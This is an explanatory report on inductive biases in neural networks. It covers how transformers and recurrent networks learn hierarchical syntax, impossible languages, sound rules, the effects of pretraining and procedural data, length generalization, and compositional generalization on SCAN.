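In the longer statement, "that don't dance" is a relative clause describing the zebras. The first auxiliary, "don't", belongs to that clause, and a learner has to group the words into phrases to see that "do" is the auxiliary that moves.

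Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions like the one about zebras that don't dance, yet all of them learn the hierarchical rule. Their experience fits both rules, so he concluded that humans have an innate bias toward rules based on phrase structure, an argument known as the poverty of the stimulus. Crain and Nakayama (1987) found that children do follow the hierarchical rule. Pullum and Scholz (2002) dispute that children rarely hear questions like the zebra one. Other critics accept that they do, but propose a less specific bias, such as a general preference for simple explanations, or think that children also use the meanings of sentences to learn the rule.

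Neural networks make the argument testable, because the experimenter controls all of a network's training data. McCoy and colleagues generated sentences from a small artificial grammar with 75 words and trained networks both to copy statements and to turn them into questions. The training questions came only from statements for which both rules give the same answer, which had either no relative clause or one after the main verb, as in "the newts do see my yak who does fly". Statements such as "the newts who don't fly do see my yak" appeared in training only for copying, and at test time the networks had to turn them into questions. Most networks got parts of the answer wrong, so the main score was how often the first word was the auxiliary that the hierarchical rule predicts. The networks almost always began with one of the two auxiliaries, so a score near zero means that a network followed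 the linear rule.

Success on one task could come from a quirk of that task, so the researchers added a second. The network had to put "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The verb becomes "swims" if it agrees with its subject (the hierarchical rule) and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun (the linear rule). In the training examples, both rules gave the same form.

### A network shaped like a tree

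McCoy and colleagues first tested recurrent networks, combining three kinds of recurrent unit with three attention settings and training each combination from 100 random starting points. On questions, one combination began with the correct auxiliary in a median of 78% of cases and another in a median of 64%, while the rest favoured the linear rule. One combination's score ranged from 17% to 90% depending only on the random seed. On the tense task, all of these networks followed the linear rule almost without exception, so the successes on questions did not show a general bias toward hierarchy.

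Small design details mattered more than expected. LSTMs can count without limit because the values in their memory are unbounded, and counting helps a network track word positions. When McCoy and colleagues bounded those values, the LSTM's score on questions rose from 5% to 43%.

Only one design followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. It computed along the sentence's parse tree, a diagram of how words group into phrases, by merging the vectors of neighbouring phrases until one vector represented the whole sentence. Its decoder then expanded that vector along the tree of the output sentence. It scored 99% on questions and 94% on tense. The trees had to be correct: the same network scored 5% and 7% when every tree had the same, linguistically meaningless shape. An ordinary recurrent network scored only 35% and 0% when brackets in its text marked the correct phrases.

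The tree shape favored this outcome but did not force it. The same design learned the linear rule perfectly when the researchers trained it on data that only that rule fits. The design is a poor model of a child learning grammar, because the researchers supplied a correct tree for every statement and every answer.

### Transformers follow the linear rule until they don't

Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, ran the test on small three-layer encoder-decoder transformers. They trained the models until accuracy on held-out examples of the familiar kind stopped improving. The transformers did very well on those examples but had the worst score of any design on the new questions, a median of 0.03%. The results were almost the same for all ten random seeds.

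They also failed on tasks that McCoy and colleagues had not used. To negate "because the cat will swim the bird will sing", the networks put "not" after the first verb, where it negates the swimming instead of the singing. In "the boy by the king sees himself", they linked "himself" to "king", the nearest noun. Petty and Frank concluded that the grammatical successes of large transformers come mainly from the size of their training sets.

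Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, then kept training for 300,000 steps, long after accuracy on familiar sentences had levelled off. Average accuracy on the new questions was below 40% when earlier studies would have stopped, but it rose to nearly 90%. On the tense task it rose from below 50% to nearly 80%. This late improvement is a form of grokking, as in modular addition. Murty and colleagues attributed the earlier failures to stopping training too early.

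Depth also affected whether networks learned the hierarchical rule. Networks with two or ten layers rarely did, while most of those with an intermediate number did. Murty and colleagues measured how closely each network's internal computation resembled a tree. Networks of the best depth scored highest on this measure, but they did not stand out in the size of their weights or the concentration of their attention. Even in the networks that failed, the tree that best matched the internal computation was close to the correct one, so a network can contain traces of the right structure without using it to choose the right verb.

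### Predicting every word

Murty and colleagues had trained for longer than the earlier studies, but they had also changed the training objective. Petty and Frank had trained their networks to produce only the answer, while Murty and colleagues had trained language models, which must also predict every word of the statement. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, separated the two changes by training transformers for as long as Murty and colleagues had, with five objectives on five tasks in English and German. Besides language modelling, the objectives included producing only the answer, choosing the auxiliary from a list, and filling in blanks.

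Only language modelling gave good results on all five tasks. Its average on English questions and tense was about 75%, with some seeds at 100% and others well below. The other objectives did well on one or two tasks each. Models trained on them averaged no more than 60% on English questions at any depth, width or number of attention heads tested. The objective had the same effect on a recurrent network, which followed the hierarchical rule on questions when trained as a language model but not when trained only to produce the answer, so attention is unlikely to be the source of the bias.

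A plausible reason is that a network can copy a statement, or move one word of it, without learning its structure. A language model also has to predict each word of the statement from the words before it. After "my unicorn who doesn't sing", it predicts "does" more reliably if it has linked the verb to "unicorn". This explanation is incomplete, because on German questions and on passive sentences some networks did equally well when training scored only their answers.

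Ahuja and colleagues also searched for subnetworks in a partly trained language model that scored 30% on the new questions. They did this by switching off attention heads without changing the weights. One selection of heads scored 100%, and another scored 0% while still handling the familiar sentences perfectly, so the model contained both the hierarchical rule and the linear one. The linear rule could be isolated after about 6,000 training steps and the hierarchical rule after about 9,000, and both remained in the network through the rest of training. When the researchers added 10,000 training examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, they could no longer find a linear subnetwork.

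### Why the hierarchical rule can be the simpler one

Although moving the first auxiliary sounds simpler than moving the main one, Ahuja and colleagues argue that the comparison changes when a model has to account for whole sentences. A phrase such as "my zebra by the yaks" can be a subject or an object. A hierarchical grammar describes the phrase once and reuses that description in both places, while a grammar that generates words strictly from left to right has to describe it separately for each place because it must keep track of what comes next.

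They tested the idea with Bayes' rule, which scores a grammar $G$ on data $D$ by

$$\log p(G \mid D) = \log p(G) + \log p(D \mid G) + \text{constant}.$$

The term $\log p(G)$ is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules, and $\log p(D \mid G)$ is higher for grammars that make the data more probable. The researchers compared four grammars for present-tense sentences on two training sets, one with 120 sentence patterns and one with 12. All scores are log probabilities, so a score closer to zero is better.

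| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 patterns | Fit, 120 patterns | Total, 120 patterns | Total, 12 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| A list of all the patterns | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any kind of word after any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 patterns, the hierarchical grammar scores best overall because it is much shorter than the linear one and fits only slightly worse. With 12 patterns, the crude grammar in the last row scores best because there is too little structure to justify a longer description. Transformers behaved consistently with these results. Those trained on the 120-pattern set made the verb agree with its subject almost every time, while those trained on the 12-pattern set applied neither rule more often than the other.

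This result agrees with the preference for simple functions that Bhattamishra and colleagues measured in transformers, but it is a correlation across two versions of one task. The researchers wrote the grammars by hand, and other grammars could score better. The main result still held when they shortened the grammars automatically and varied how strongly the score penalized length.

### The sentences that decide

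If variety in the data matters, some sentences may matter more than others. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) identified the decisive ones by keeping all the ambiguous questions in the training set and changing only the statements the network had to copy. They trained networks from 50 random seeds on each version.

None of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule when the training data had no statements in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, a structure linguists call centre embedding. Adding statements with the clause at the end did not help. When all the statements were centre-embedded, such as "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. A network can predict the verb in an ordinary sentence from the noun just before it, but in a centre-embedded sentence the network has to look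 past a clause of unpredictable length, and a rule based on phrases does that more simply than a rule based on distance. In the tense task, results improved as the share of centre-embedded sentences rose from 5% to 50%.

The training set therefore did contain evidence of hierarchy, in its statements but not its questions, and the networks applied what they learned from the statements to questions. Children hear statements of that kind too. The recurrent networks of McCoy and colleagues were trained to copy the same statements but mostly did not benefit from them, which suggests that a network needs both suitable data and an objective that rewards learning from it.

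In many networks, accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect while accuracy on new ones swung up and down during training and never settled. The runs that did stabilize on the question task ended at either 100% or 0% accuracy on new sentences, and the mix of statements determined how often each happened. Networks that saw few different sentence structures tended to memorize individual patterns.

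### Building in a stack

An architecture can also favour hierarchy without the network being given the phrase structure, for example by including a stack, a store from which the last item in comes out first. A program that analyses "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" can put "zebras" on the stack, put the relative clause on top, and remove the clause when it ends. "Zebras" is then back on top when the program reaches "do", however long the clause was.

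In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) replaced ordinary attention with a stack in one or two of a transformer's five layers. At each token, the layer assigns weights to three actions (adding an item, removing one, or leaving the stack alone) and blends the results, so training can adjust the weights gradually. A more complex version tracks every possible sequence of actions at once, so it doesn't have to commit to one analysis of an unfinished sentence.

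They trained networks of about 200,000 weights as language models and measured the probability each one gave to the complete correct question. The transformer with one elaborate stack layer averaged 32%. Earlier networks had typically scored 0% on complete questions, except the tree-shaped one, which scored 69% when given the correct trees. A plain transformer in the same experiment usually began with the right auxiliary, but its complete answers followed the linear rule.

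The stack strengthened the bias toward the hierarchical rule but didn't guarantee that a network would follow it. On the tense task, the same network did best of those tested but still followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. On German questions and passive sentences, plain transformers already favoured the hierarchical rule. Recurrent networks with a stack failed even on familiar sentences, probably because their fixed-size state made copying hard.

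### Languages that no one could speak

A learner with human biases should have trouble with languages that humans can't learn. In 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility", and took this as proof that such programs can't explain human language. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim on GPT-2 small, an early language model. They altered a corpus of English in about a dozen ways, trained five models from scratch on each version, and compared how well the models predicted new text in the version they were trained on.

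| Version | "She feeds the three hungry cats" | How much worse than English |
|---|---|---|
| New random order for every sentence | any order | most |
| One fixed scramble for each sentence length | cats she hungry feeds three the | a lot |
| Scrambled in groups of three | the she feeds cats three hungry | a little |
| Every other word first | she the hungry feeds three cats | a little |
| Everything after a random marker reversed | she feeds [marker] cats hungry three the | a little |
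| Verb ending placed four words late | she feed the three hungry cats -s | hardly at all |

English was the easiest in every comparison. The verb-ending language is the most interesting because linguists often claim that no human language has a rule that depends on counting words. Overall prediction was nearly as good as in English, so Kallini and colleagues looked at the ending itself. Models trained on the counting rule learned where the ending belongs, but less firmly than models trained with the ending right after the verb. Both kinds of model passed information about whether the subject was singular or plural through their layers in the same way. The English-like models developed this mechanism sooner, after about 1,500 training steps.

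Kallini and colleagues think the relevant bias is toward information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to occur close together. This tendency helps a model trained to predict the next word, and may also help a listener who has to understand speech as it arrives.

### Does GPT-2 know the difference?

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. They argue that any learner would struggle with a random order, which contains nothing to learn, or with a separate scramble for each sentence length, which amounts to many languages at once. They point instead to several other impossible languages, which the models learned almost as easily as English. No learner is good at everything, so they consider failure on some languages weak evidence, but they think learning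 even one impossible language shows that the model lacks the human bias.

This objection holds when each sentence is scrambled in a new random order, because that destroys information and no learner could predict such text as well as English. But a fixed scramble can be undone, so an ideal predictor would give each scrambled sentence the same probability as its original. Any gap in how well a model predicts the two languages must then come from the learner or from limited training. GPT-2's trouble with fixed scrambles is therefore evidence of a bias, though the bias may be toward short-range patterns instead of phrase structure.

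Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment in nine languages, including Danish and Hebrew, with six alterations of each. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily than its altered version in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. Swapping neighbouring words made the language harder to learn in eight of the nine languages. Reversing whole sentences, or swapping only the first and third words, made it easier in seven of the nine. The differences between natural languages were also larger than those between a language and its altered versions, although this probably reflects word forms and vocabulary as much as grammar.

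Unlike Kallini and colleagues, Ziv and colleagues split text at spaces instead of into pieces of words, trained on text from Wikipedia, and left out the usual gradual increase of the learning rate at the start. They concede that such choices could change the results, but add that a method for measuring human-like bias shouldn't be so sensitive to them.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) also trained GPT-2 small and found a large gap, with a final prediction error of 0.83 on natural language, 1.63 on a version with a parity-based rule for negation, and 1.81 on reversed text. Reversal more than doubled the error in this study, but it made little difference in Kallini and colleagues' experiments and often helped in Ziv and colleagues'. The 2026 study trained only one model per language, so it can't show how much its gaps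 would vary by chance. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects to the way Kallini and colleagues rank their languages, because structures missing from every human language are all equally absent. That undermines the ranking, but not the comparison of each altered language with English.

Kallini and colleagues, Ziv and colleagues and the 2026 study all trained GPT-2, a design from 2019. They disagree most about simple, reversible changes to a language, perhaps because those results depend on how the model is trained. The evidence about humans is also indirect, because nobody can raise a child on reversed English. It comes from the absence of such languages in the world and from scans suggesting that people process possible and impossible rules in different brain regions.

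### Patterns of sound

Sound rules are a cleaner test, because linguists know more precisely which ones occur. About 94% of the sound changes in one large database depend only on a short window of neighbouring sounds. Most of the others are patterns like vowel harmony in Turkish and Finnish, where the vowels of a word must match no matter how many consonants separate them. No known language has a rule that applies across exactly two intervening sounds.

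Elsner and Black (2026), in *Sub-regular inductive biases in a phonological transformer*, taught invented rules to ByT5, a transformer that reads one byte at a time and that Google had trained on text in many languages. Each rule changed "a" after an earlier "e". Depending on the rule, the two letters were adjacent, separated by one letter, separated by two letters, or any distance apart. Among the three rules with fixed distances, ByT5 needed fewer examples to learn those with shorter distances.

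On long-distance rules, ByT5 learned the counting rule, which depends on exactly two intervening letters, faster than the harmony-like rule, while people favour harmony. The researchers then trained separate versions of ByT5, each on 50,000 randomly generated rules of one family. Only the version trained on rules that skip irrelevant letters learned harmony faster than the counting rule. It still learned the other kinds of rule, so the training had changed its bias without limiting which rules it could learn.

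The models learned a rule triggered by the preceding letter more easily than one triggered by the following letter, but human languages show the opposite tendency, with about twice as many sound assimilations triggered by the following sound. After ten examples of each relevant situation, the version prepared on local rules was perfect on the first kind of rule and scored 0.83 on the second, on a scale where always copying the input scores zero. Elsner and Black attribute the difference to the models reading strictly from left to right, whereas a speaker plans the next sound while producing the current one.

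ByT5 had already been trained on a great deal of human language and could have learned its preference for nearby letters from that data, so the experiment doesn't show that the preference comes from the transformer's design.

### As many words as a child hears

Large language models are trained on trillions of words, while a child hears fewer than 100 million. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, much of it transcribed speech and simple text. The models are then tested on grammar and other language skills. Kallini and colleagues used the BabyLM corpus as their English text and made all their altered versions of English from it.

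The organizers reported that the best entries in the first round used a modified transformer and outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. The modifications were general improvements to attention, normalization and the feed-forward layers, and none added rules of grammar. Many teams presented the data in order of difficulty, as if teaching a child, but this mostly failed. In the 2024 round, the winning design combined two objectives, predicting the next word and filling in blanks. Results also improved with the amount of computation used in training, which can increase even when the number of words is fixed, because a model can train on the same sentence many times.

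### Two readings of the evidence

Nativists such as Bowers and Mitchell take the experiments to show how a learner behaves without humans' innate capacity for language. Children reliably learn the hierarchical rule. The language models of Ahuja and colleagues learned it about three-quarters of the time, after 24 passes through 100,000 short examples, and the rule a network learned could depend on its random seed. The same architecture also learns counting rules that no human language has. Bowers and Mitchell add that language models need many orders of magnitude more language data than infants, and that a 2025 attempt to give networks language-like biases through pretraining barely improved how efficiently they learned.

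The BabyLM results weaken the complaint about data quantity, at least for tests of grammar. The uneven results on questions may also be partly due to how simplified the experiments are. McCoy and colleagues, whose findings are the best evidence for built-in structure, point out that their networks lacked cues that children have, including intonation and a world that the sentences describe. Training on only 75 words and two tasks also gives a network little pressure to learn a grammar that covers a whole language.

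Futrell and Mahowald defend the learning-based view that a general learner trying to predict language will find phrase structure because it is the most economical account of the data. Results from Ahuja and colleagues and from Qin and colleagues support this directly. Their networks had no built-in trees, yet they learned the hierarchical rule when the sentences were varied and included interrupted clauses. Nativists can answer that this relocates the problem, because the networks needed a particular objective, a suitable depth and a particular type of sentence, and a child has to succeed without anyone tuning those conditions. DuSell and Cotterell add that a bias always belongs to the learner, since one could construct a learner that ignores any hint in its data. They think it is more useful to ask whether a fairly simple learner, with few assumptions about the task, can learn hierarchical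 structure. Their stack is one candidate, and it assumes something about language in general but nothing about English.

The two sides also disagree about how strong a bias must be to explain why some languages don't exist. Bowers and Mitchell treat any impossible language that a model learns as a refutation. Elsner and Black think a preference is enough, because changes in a language regularly leave children with evidence that fits two grammars, and they learn the favoured one. Small preferences can add up over generations. If each generation kept a disfavoured pattern 95% of the time and nothing brought it back, fewer than 1% of the languages that started with it would still have it after 90 generations. Ziv and colleagues accept that this process could enlarge small differences in learnability, but a model of it would still need to start from differences in the right direction.

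## Can training data supply the biases that the architecture lacks?

Elsner and Black changed which sound rules ByT5 learned fastest by first training it on thousands of invented rules. AI developers do something similar on a larger scale when they train a network on a large body of data (pretraining) and then train it further on fewer examples of a particular task (fine-tuning). Pretraining acts as an inductive bias because it affects which function the network learns when several fit the new examples, even though the architecture stays the same.

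### How earlier training becomes a bias

A model with two weights shows how earlier training can supply a bias. It predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its only training example pairs the input (1, 1) with the target 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount because both inputs are 1. If it starts from (0, 0), it ends at (1, 1). If earlier training has left the weights at (3, 1), it ends at (2, 0). For the new input (1, 0), the model that started from (0, 0) predicts 1, and the one that started from (3, 1) predicts 2.

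When predictions depend linearly on the weights, as they do here, gradient descent ends at the fit closest to its starting point $w_0$:

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w}\ \|w - w_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } w \text{ fitting the data.}$$

Pretraining determines $w_0$. Large networks aren't linear in their weights, so the formula is only a rough guide to them.

Jiang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability in Deep Learning*, distinguish learned inductive bias, which a model gains from pretraining, from designed inductive bias, such as the locality of convolutional networks. They note that pretrained transformers with hundreds of millions of weights can generalize well after fine-tuning on a few hundred or thousand labelled examples. One explanation they cite is that pretraining reduces the number of independent directions in which fine-tuning has to move the weights. Fine-tuning may therefore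 search among fewer functions in a larger pretrained model than in a smaller one.

Unlike a built-in bias, a learned one can be incomplete. The GPT-2 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, for example, had only partly learned to ignore shifts in position. A learned bias can also be hidden, as in the network where Ahuja and colleagues found both the hierarchical and the linear rule for English questions, and later training can overwrite it. Unmasked attention, by contrast, treats its input as a set however long it is trained.

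### Looking forwards and looking back

Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested whether pretraining removes limits that theory predicts for transformers. Their simple tasks require a model to retrieve or copy tokens from its input. For example, the input might be `k 7 m 3 m 9`, followed by a separator and the query `m`. Depending on the version of the task, the model has to return the token after the first `m` (3), before the first `m` (7), after the last `m` (9) or before the last `m` (3). In other versions, the query occurs only once in the input, or the model has to copy the whole string, forwards or backwards.

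Huang and colleagues' theory of length generalization treats the forward and backward directions alike. It predicts that finding the first occurrence of a token generalizes to longer inputs but finding the last one doesn't.

The researchers gave the tasks to four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with strings of 10 to 50 characters and a few solved examples in the prompt. They then fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights on strings of up to 100 tokens and tested it on strings of 101 to 200.

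| Task | Predicted to carry over to longer inputs | Pretrained models, short strings | Fine-tuned model, longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token next to a query that occurs once | yes | better after the query than before it | perfect |
| Token next to the first of several occurrences | yes | poor | perfect |
| Token next to the last of several occurrences | no | poor | worse than on trained lengths |
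| Copying a string without repeats | yes | better forwards than backwards | perfect |
| Copying a string with repeats | no | nearly perfect forwards, worse backwards | worse than on trained lengths |

Every pretrained model was better at copying forward than backward, even when the prompt contained only examples and no words like "right" or "before". The architecture doesn't cause this difference, and fine-tuning largely removed it. Veitsman and colleagues traced it to two kinds of attention head: induction heads, which copy the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, and anti-induction heads, which copy the token before it. Switching off the induction heads ruined forward copying and hardly affected backward copying, and switching off the anti-induction heads did the reverse. Pretraining had left the anti-induction heads weaker, and fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened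 them. They were probably weaker because predicting the next word rewards forward copying much more often, though the researchers didn't examine the models' pretraining data.

Pretraining also made some theoretically hard tasks look easy. The models copied short strings with repeated tokens almost perfectly but did badly at finding a token's first occurrence, which the theory rates as easier. The predicted weakness in copying reappeared when the models had to copy about 500 tokens of random "lorem ipsum" text. Errors started almost exclusively at tokens that were followed by different tokens in different places, where an induction head can't determine which continuation to copy. The models copied passages from new scientific papers perfectly, probably because the meaning of the text indicated the right continuation.

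Some practical tasks have the same structure. Llama 3 models could list the commits in a software project's history almost perfectly in the order given, but were less accurate in reverse order. Occasional errors also matter when copying long identifiers or DNA sequences, and Veitsman and colleagues suggest using a copy-and-paste tool for this.

Veitsman and colleagues conclude that pretraining "cannot fundamentally rewrite the architecture's core inductive biases", but their evidence is narrower than that. Their fine-tuning results come from a single model with a learned position table, and the theory has been proved only for such tables and for models with no positional encoding (NoPE). They found that models with rotary embeddings also matched the predictions. However, Altabaa and colleagues found that some small transformers with relative encodings could find the most recent occurrence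 in strings eight times longer than those in training. Veitsman and colleagues also leave open whether the limit matters for a model whose training already covers very long inputs.

### Pretraining on data without meaning

Ordinary text mixes facts, grammar and many kinds of reasoning, so it is hard to tell which part produced a given bias. Procedural data, which a simple program generates, is easier to study. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) pretrained small GPT-2-style transformers on one procedure at a time. The procedures included matching nested brackets, repeating the input, deleting repeated tokens, and running a cellular automaton, which updates a row of bits by a fixed local rule. They then fine-tuned each network on another task, such as adding, sorting, or finding one item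 in a long list (the "haystack" task).

With a suitable procedure, pretraining beat a random start on every task. For multiplication, it also beat pretraining on web text. The benefit often came from only some of the weights. Networks pretrained to repeat their input scored 18.8% on the haystack task when they kept all their pretrained weights, but 99.0% when they kept only the attention layers and the rest started at random. The table shows accuracy for two other procedures, which the researchers also combined.

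| Pretrained weights used | Haystack | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, from deleting repeats | 18.9% | 53.4% | 44.6% | 93.5% |
| Attention only, from deleting repeats | 88.9% | 81.1% | 54.4% | 98.1% |
| All, from the automaton | 10.5% | 69.6% | 91.0% | 76.9% |
| Attention from deleting repeats, feed-forward layers from the automaton | 94.4% | 80.3% | 82.9% | 99.4% |

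The combined network did reasonably well on all four tasks, which neither procedure achieved alone. Results varied a lot between runs, by around 27 points for the first two haystack scores, so small differences in the table mean little.

Pretraining could help a network only because it leaves the weights at a better size than random ones. Shinnick and colleagues tested this by shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer before fine-tuning, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Shuffling removed much of the benefit on the haystack task and addition. Part of the benefit survived on sorting and predicting text, so some of the gain on those tasks came from size alone. They also added random noise to the pretrained weights, which reduced the benefit on every task, and more noise reduced it further.

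The designers influenced these results considerably by choosing the procedures. A network that practises matching nested brackets has to look back for an earlier token, as the haystack task also requires, even though no one wrote a search method into its weights. Choosing good procedures is still mostly trial and error. Nested brackets helped with the haystack task while brackets that match without nesting did not, and Shinnick and colleagues can't explain the difference. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) distinguishes two possible sources of the benefit, a resemblance between the procedure and the later task, and a more general change in the network's bias. It cites a case that supports the second, in which pretraining on formal languages improved transformers for images.

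It is less certain whether such data helps language models at a useful scale. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a 2025 study of a model with a billion weights found data from formal languages more valuable per token than natural language. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested three kinds of synthetic data on models with 561 to 708 million weights. Training on synthetic data first could help when there was little natural text, provided it was added to the ordinary training and did not replace any of it, but the benefit shrank as the amount of text grew. Even with only 100 million tokens of natural text, training on that text several times worked better than every synthetic curriculum. Mixing in synthetic data throughout training kept the models good at the synthetic tasks but did not significantly improve their predictions of ordinary text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives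 Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) finds a benefit that persists in larger training runs but does not come from teaching the model grammar.

### Longer inputs by way of a related task

Small transformers that learn to add short numbers usually fail on longer ones. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that training on longer inputs for a related task can help. They trained six-layer transformers with rotary embeddings on reversed addition of numbers with up to 16 digits and on two partial tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits. One partial task is to add each column without carrying, and the other is to mark the columns that receive a carry.

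To add 653 and 249 with the digits reversed, as 356 + 942, a network can first add each pair of digits without carrying, which gives 298. The tens and the hundreds each receive a carry, so the 9 becomes 0 and the 8 becomes 9. The result is 209, which is 902 in reverse. A network that can both add without carrying and find the carries on 32-digit numbers has nearly everything it needs to do full addition at that length.

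Transformers trained only on addition failed beyond 16 digits, while those that also practised the partial tasks often succeeded up to about 32. Subtraction worked as a partner task too. Similar pairings helped transformers handle longer inputs when copying strings, reversing strings while changing the case of letters, and finding paths through mazes. Pairing addition with copying the first number, which has the same format as addition, gave no gain, so longer inputs alone were not enough. Related tasks also shared attention heads, and the gain generally extended further when two tasks used the heads more similarly.

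Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, which no training task had covered, so the networks had not learned to add numbers of arbitrary length. The gain was largest when the longer task was at most about twice as long as the shorter one. Accuracy between 17 and 32 digits fluctuated during training and depended on the random starting weights. Cai and colleagues supplied the longer tasks and divided addition into parts, and the networks learned to combine the parts.

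Pretraining on natural text can have a similar effect without anyone designing a partner task. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned versions of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, saved at different points in pretraining. On addition and on mazes, the later versions did better on inputs longer than those in fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model could not solve these problems, since its accuracy on addition was near zero and the maze symbols were new to it. However, the pretraining data also included program code, and nobody knows which part of the data helped.

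Rotary embeddings gave a larger gain than no positional encoding (NoPE), whereas Kazemnejad and colleagues ranked NoPE higher for tasks learned one at a time. Training data can therefore change which architectural choice works best.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

The oldest argument that some abilities need a built-in mechanism concerns systematic combination, the ability to reuse known parts in new arrangements. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, observed that mental abilities come in related groups. For example, anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Ann to Claire", and vice versa.

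A system of symbols accounts for this easily. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, write the first sentence as $I(a,b,c)$, where $I$ stands for introducing and the letters for the people. A system that builds this formula from its parts can also build $I(b,a,c)$, unless an extra rule blocks it. A neural network can represent the whole sentence as one pattern of numbers that doesn't contain Ann or Bill as separate parts, so its ability to represent one sentence doesn't guarantee that it can represent the other.

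If a language had only four sentences, $aRa$, $aRb$, $bRa$ and $bRb$, a network could store them in a list and answer every question about them correctly. But the list would work just as well with three sentences, so it doesn't explain why every speaker knows all four. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, for instance by implementing a symbol system, but they objected that the network's design doesn't explain why minds are always systematic. In this report's terms, they wanted systematicity to be built in, so showing that some network learned it would not have met their objection.

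### Jump, twice

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) turned the argument into a test called SCAN, in which a model translates a simple command into a list of actions. For example, "jump" becomes JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. A small grammar with 13 words generates all 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of recurrent networks and tested them on commands left out of training.

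| Commands kept out of training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| All commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All commands that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All commands that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

In each of the last two tests, the networks saw one command, "jump" or "turn left", many times on its own in training and then had to use it in combinations like "jump twice". Training also included commands like "walk twice" and "run twice". The networks succeeded with "turn left", probably because its action appears in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left". The action JUMP appeared only in the answer to "jump", so nothing in training linked it to the other verbs.

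When the researchers added a few combined commands with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3% with 8 examples, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The networks needed these examples to learn that "jump" combines with other words as "walk" does, and they learned it gradually. Attention alone does not solve the problem, since a standard transformer got 99.27% of the held-out "jump" commands wrong in a later test by the same researchers.

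One response was to build the missing structure into the architecture. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) used a network that processes words' roles separately from their meanings, which substantially improved results on SCAN over other recurrent networks.

### Practice on many small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept a standard transformer with 1.4 million weights and changed its training data. In each of 100,000 training episodes, the transformer had to work out a new miniature language from examples. Four words stood for coloured circles and three for operations on them, such as repeating a circle three times. The transformer received up to 14 solved examples and a new instruction, and had to produce the output for that instruction. Because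 the words changed meaning from one episode to the next, it couldn't memorize their meanings and had to learn how to infer them from the examples and combine them.

Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of problem to 25 people, who answered correctly 80.7% of the time. The best of ten trained transformers was always correct when it gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers according to its probabilities, it was correct 82.4% of the time and made some of the same mistakes as people. This similarity is partly by design, because Lake and Baroni included typical human mistakes in the training answers, at about the rate people made them.

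The method also reduced the error rate on combinations with "jump" in SCAN from 99.27% to 0.22%. Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of words of the same type between episodes, so "jump" might mean WALK in one and LOOK in another. This taught the transformer that verbs are interchangeable, which the earlier networks had no way to infer. The designers put this assumption into the training distribution, and the transformer learned to use it. The error rate was still 100% on SCAN commands with longer outputs than in training. Lake and Baroni say that the method works when a new problem resembles the training episodes but does not by itself extend to new kinds of problems.

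Goodale and Mascarenhas tested how narrow that range is. They kept the language from the human experiment, in which "surround" puts one colour on both sides of another, "thrice" repeats a colour and "after" swaps the order of two parts. They then gave the best transformer 100 random instructions to interpret, each with every possible assignment of words to colours. It got 51 right under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

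The instruction "red surround blue after blue thrice" should produce three blue circles, then red, blue, red. The transformer gave this answer in 46% of cases, and its accuracy rises to 70% if another reading of the instruction is also accepted. It had no trouble with "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which produces six blue circles. Its accuracy also depended on which colour the examples showed only on its own, ranging from 16% for yellow to 62% for green, although the rule is the same for every colour.

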